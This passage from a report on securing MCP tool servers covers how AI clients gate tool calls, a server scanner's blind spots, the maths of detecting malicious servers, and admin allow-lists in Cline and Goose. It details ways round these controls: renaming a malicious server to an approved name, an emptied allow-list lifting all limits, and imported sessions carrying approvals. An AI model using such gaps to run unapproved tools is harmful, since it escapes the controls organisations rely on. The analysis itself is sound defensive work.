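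| Neither allow-list nor prompt | 20.0% |

In one in five clients, the model can call any tool on any connected server, and the user can prevent this only by disconnecting the server. Most of these clients keep a log, which might help afterwards. About 3.5% of all clients have none of the three controls.

The logging figure from Majeed and colleagues includes every client that recorded any part of its dealings with tool servers, even just the connection. An auditor needs the inputs and results, and the study doesn't show how many clients keep those.

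A language model classified most of the clients from their source code. When the researchers checked 30 clients by hand, they agreed with 96.5% of its labels, so the overall results are probably right. But the sample included only public GitHub projects with at least ten stars, and each project counts once regardless of how many users it has. The percentages therefore don't describe Claude or ChatGPT, or the experience of a typical user. The study also didn't count how many client makers can block a server for all their users.

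Approval prompts can protect users less than they seem to. The client 5ire asks whether to allow a tool once, always or never, and a user who chooses "always" won't see the question again. Goose acts without asking by default, according to its May documentation, although since October it has asked new users to choose a mode during setup. In late November it also fixed a flaw in imported sessions, which are saved conversations that one person can pass to another. A session could carry stored approvals, so tools might have run as soon as the recipient loaded it.

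### The limits of a free scanner

Makers who want to examine servers before listing them can also use an existing scanner. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) describes a free one called mcp-sec-audit. One part searches the source code and tool descriptions for signs of risky abilities, such as running commands or writing files. The other runs the server in a sandbox, sends it hostile inputs and records what it does to files, processes and the network.

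They tried both parts on nine servers that a security company had deliberately built with weaknesses. The code search flagged both servers written in Python but none of the seven written in JavaScript, which it can't yet analyse. It gave all seven a risk score of zero, so a maker that relied on the score would have listed them as the safest of the nine. The package postmark-mcp came from npm, which distributes JavaScript, so the code search would not have been able to analyse it either.

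The sandbox flagged all nine servers. But five of the JavaScript servers received the same score, 60.7 out of 100, although their weaknesses ranged from a misleading name to outdated packages. The sandbox may have reacted more to something these servers had in common, such as the way they started, than to their individual weaknesses. Huang and colleagues included no harmless servers in this test, so it can't show how often the sandbox raises a false alarm.

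The sandbox also takes more work to run, because it needs a Linux machine, containers with special privileges and an image built by hand. A company with a security team could set this up in a day or two, but a volunteer who maintains a client might use only the code search. That volunteer would need to show unsupported servers as "not scanned" and never as zero.

Even a perfect version would show only what a server can do, and an honest server for reading financial reports has to read files. A directory would still need somebody to decide whether that ability fits the server's purpose.

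### How many calls a maker can see

Large makers have another advantage, which comes from the number of calls. Suppose a server misbehaves in one call out of 1,000, and a maker examines every call its users send to that server and recognises each bad one. The formula for audits then gives these results:

| Calls a day to the server | Chance of seeing a bad call on the first day | Time until the chance reaches 95% |
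|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5% | About 60 days |
| 500 | 39% | About 6 days |
| 10,000 | Over 99.99% | About 7 hours |

A maker with 10,000 calls a day would almost certainly see the problem within a day, while one with 50 might need two months. If 200 of the small makers pooled their logs, they would have 10,000 calls a day between them and could see the problem just as quickly.

False alarms add to the large maker's advantage. With one false alarm per 1,000 harmless calls, as in the earlier example, it would see about ten alarms a day from an honest server and 20 from the malicious one. An honest server would reach 20 on only about one day in 300, so the large maker has good reason to investigate after one day. The small maker would need 200 days to collect as many calls. Until then, it might see an alarm every ten days from the malicious server and every 20 days from an honest one, a difference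 that is hard to distinguish from chance.

How soon a client catches a bad server depends on how many calls it sends to that server. If a small client spread its 50 daily calls evenly over ten servers, each would get five, and the client would need about 20 months to have a 95% chance of catching one bad server. Large clients have this problem too, because one may handle millions of calls a day and still send only 50 to an obscure server. New malicious servers usually start out obscure, unless they imitate something popular.

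A small client maker can partly compensate by allowing only a few servers. It could read the code of 20 servers in about 20 hours and pin those versions until the next review. The remaining calls would also be concentrated on fewer servers, which would make an audit more informative. Users would have less choice, and some would switch to a client that accepts every server.

Makers of local clients such as Cline and Goose may see none of their users' tool calls. The maker of an open-source client with a million users could therefore have less evidence than a small web service has. Users could volunteer their logs, but they would have to trust the maker with the private data in them.

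### Sharing alarms instead of logs

Pooling logs exposes the same data to more people. If the travel agency joined a pool, the other members might learn its customers' names and how many flights it had booked. Removing the contents would prevent most of this exposure but also remove much of the information a detector needs, as Zavrak's tests showed.

In many cases, client makers could warn each other about a bad server without sharing their logs. Suppose 200 small clients use the same server, and each blocks it after seeing one bad call. If they work alone, there are 200 bad calls in total, but if the first to notice could warn the rest immediately, there might be only one. The warning would need to identify the server and its version and describe what happened, but it wouldn't need to include customer data.

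At the false-alarm rate above, the 200 clients would together raise about ten alarms a day against every honest server, so a person should confirm a warning before other makers block the server. That person may need to see the original call, which the client could release after replacing names and addresses with invented ones.

Client makers could also safely share hashes of tool descriptions. If a server sends one description to 199 clients and a different one to another client, the difference is worth investigating, and the makers can find it without revealing any calls. The operator might just be updating its machines one at a time, or different customers might have paid for different tools.

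Someone would have to control who joins the pool, because a dishonest competitor could submit false alarms about a rival's server, just as four fake accounts could hide a skill on ClawHub. The pool would also not help against a server that attacks only one company, because the other 199 clients would have nothing to report.

Majeed and colleagues say that tool servers have no vulnerability database. OSV partly fills this gap for malware in packages, as Goose's lookup shows. But outsiders can't inspect the code of remote servers, so a shared list of them would also need evidence about their behaviour, and most of that evidence is in private logs.

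### The case for and against large gatekeepers

Large client makers see more calls and can employ reviewers, which is one argument for letting them decide which servers people may use. Stanley also argues that registries and clients should enforce security requirements rather than just publish advice, because most developers copy whatever is easiest.

Stanley cites UPnP, a set of protocols that lets devices on a home network find and control one another, as a warning. It spread quickly because it worked automatically, on the often mistaken assumption that a home network was safe. Careful operators turned UPnP off, but most people kept the insecure defaults. Stanley fears a similar split for tool servers, with well-guarded companies and many unprotected users. He argues by analogy, but the 20% of clients with neither an allow-list nor an approval prompt suggest that part of this split already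 exists.

One risk of giving a few companies this much power is that they will sometimes remove honest servers. A mistaken removal could be very expensive for a small business whose customers come through Claude. Anthropic's terms exclude liability to the developer and don't mention an appeal.

Delisting a server does less damage to its developer if users can still connect it themselves. OpenAI lets people connect a custom server for private or workspace use without publishing it in the directory, so a delisted developer can keep existing business customers unless the maker has also blocked the server. Makers should therefore require stronger evidence for a block than for a delisting. They can restore an honest server later, but nobody can recover stolen passwords, so they have good reason to suspend a server suspected of stealing passwords before investigating. That reasoning is weak when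 the server is only suspected of having a misleading description.

Self-interest is harder to rule out. Anthropic lists its own connectors beside those of other developers, some of whom may compete with it. It also excludes most servers that use AI to generate images, video or audio, a rule with no obvious connection to theft. Anthropic says that listing is free, that everyone goes through the same review and that it favors no connector. These commitments are clear, but outsiders can't check them without knowing which servers Anthropic has refused and why. But a client's maker also has a self-interested reason to police well, because it loses users' trust if its directory distributes malware.

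Appeals may work better for some developers than for others. *App Submission Flow Improvements Roundup*, on OpenAI's developer forum, includes complaints from people who had submitted an app several times and received the same rejection, for failed test cases. One developer had rerun the tests successfully and found no sign in the server's log that a reviewer had called it. Another reported that the address for replies didn't exist.

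We can't tell from these complaints about admission how often OpenAI makes mistakes, because people whose submissions went smoothly had little reason to post. But a rejected developer needs to know which test failed and when, and a large company with a contact at OpenAI could probably find out sooner than a hobbyist.

Makers could publish their removals, as Microsoft does for extensions, which would make several of these problems easier to judge. A useful record would give the server's name, the date, the rule it broke and the outcome of any appeal. Makers could withhold details that would help an attacker. They could also promise to answer appeals within a fixed time, starting with blocked servers, because the developers of those servers lose existing users as well as new ones.

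Small clients remain useful as a check on large ones. If Anthropic wrongly removed a server, people could still use it in Cline or Goose. But they could also keep using a malicious server after Anthropic had removed it, so client makers need to share their evidence.

### What organisations can enforce for their staff

An organisation can decide which servers its employees use without waiting for any of these makers, and it usually has the right to inspect their work computers.

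Cline lets administrators block all local servers, allow only certain ones, supply approved remote servers and stop employees from adding others. Changes apply to the whole team immediately, so an administrator who learned of a theft could block the server responsible in Cline within minutes.

Cline's local allow-list has two weaknesses. It compares approved names with the names in the user's settings, which the user can edit, so someone who copied a malicious server's launch command under an approved name would probably get past it. An empty list also means no restriction. If an administrator had approved only one server, then removed it because it had turned malicious, Cline would allow every local server, including that one. To prevent this, the administrator would have to block local servers altogether or leave another approved entry in place.

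Goose compares the whole launch command, which is harder to imitate. The example in its documentation approves "uvx mcp_slack", which names no version, so the command would still match if a later version of the package were malicious. Adding an exact version to the command would block later versions, but not changes in the package's dependencies. Goose downloads the allow-list again at each restart, but its documentation describes a check at installation, so it is unclear whether deleting an entry stops a server that is already installed.

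Since version 1.57.0, released on 28 October 2026, Goose has blocked servers when it can't apply the allow-list. It still allows them when its malware lookup gets no response from OSV. The difference makes sense, because an administrator who sets up an allow-list has asked for strict control, while the malware lookup runs for everybody. But Goose applies an allow-list only if a setting on the computer gives the list's address, so employees who can delete that setting can install whatever they like.

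Cline's advice depends on the size of the organisation. It suggests that teams of 5 to 20 developers review their allow-list every quarter and those of 20 to 100 every month. It says companies with more than 100 should formally approve each new server and block personal remote servers. A small team may lack time for anything stricter, but a server that turned malicious just after a quarterly review could stay on the list for three months. Pins and an automatic malware lookup would provide some protection during that period with little extra work.

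Organisations also have to find the clients they are supposed to control. Majeed and colleagues found that 85.2% of clients keep their list of servers in a file, while the other 14.8% keep it only in a database. Of the clients that use a file, only 30.7% name it mcp.json and another 12.8% name it mcp_servers.json. A search for one standard filename would therefore miss most clients.

A company whose developers use both Cline and Goose has to maintain two allow-lists, one that matches names and one that matches commands. If a developer installs a third client with no allow-list, the company can still block remote servers at the network level, but to block local ones it would need to restrict which programs can run on the laptop.
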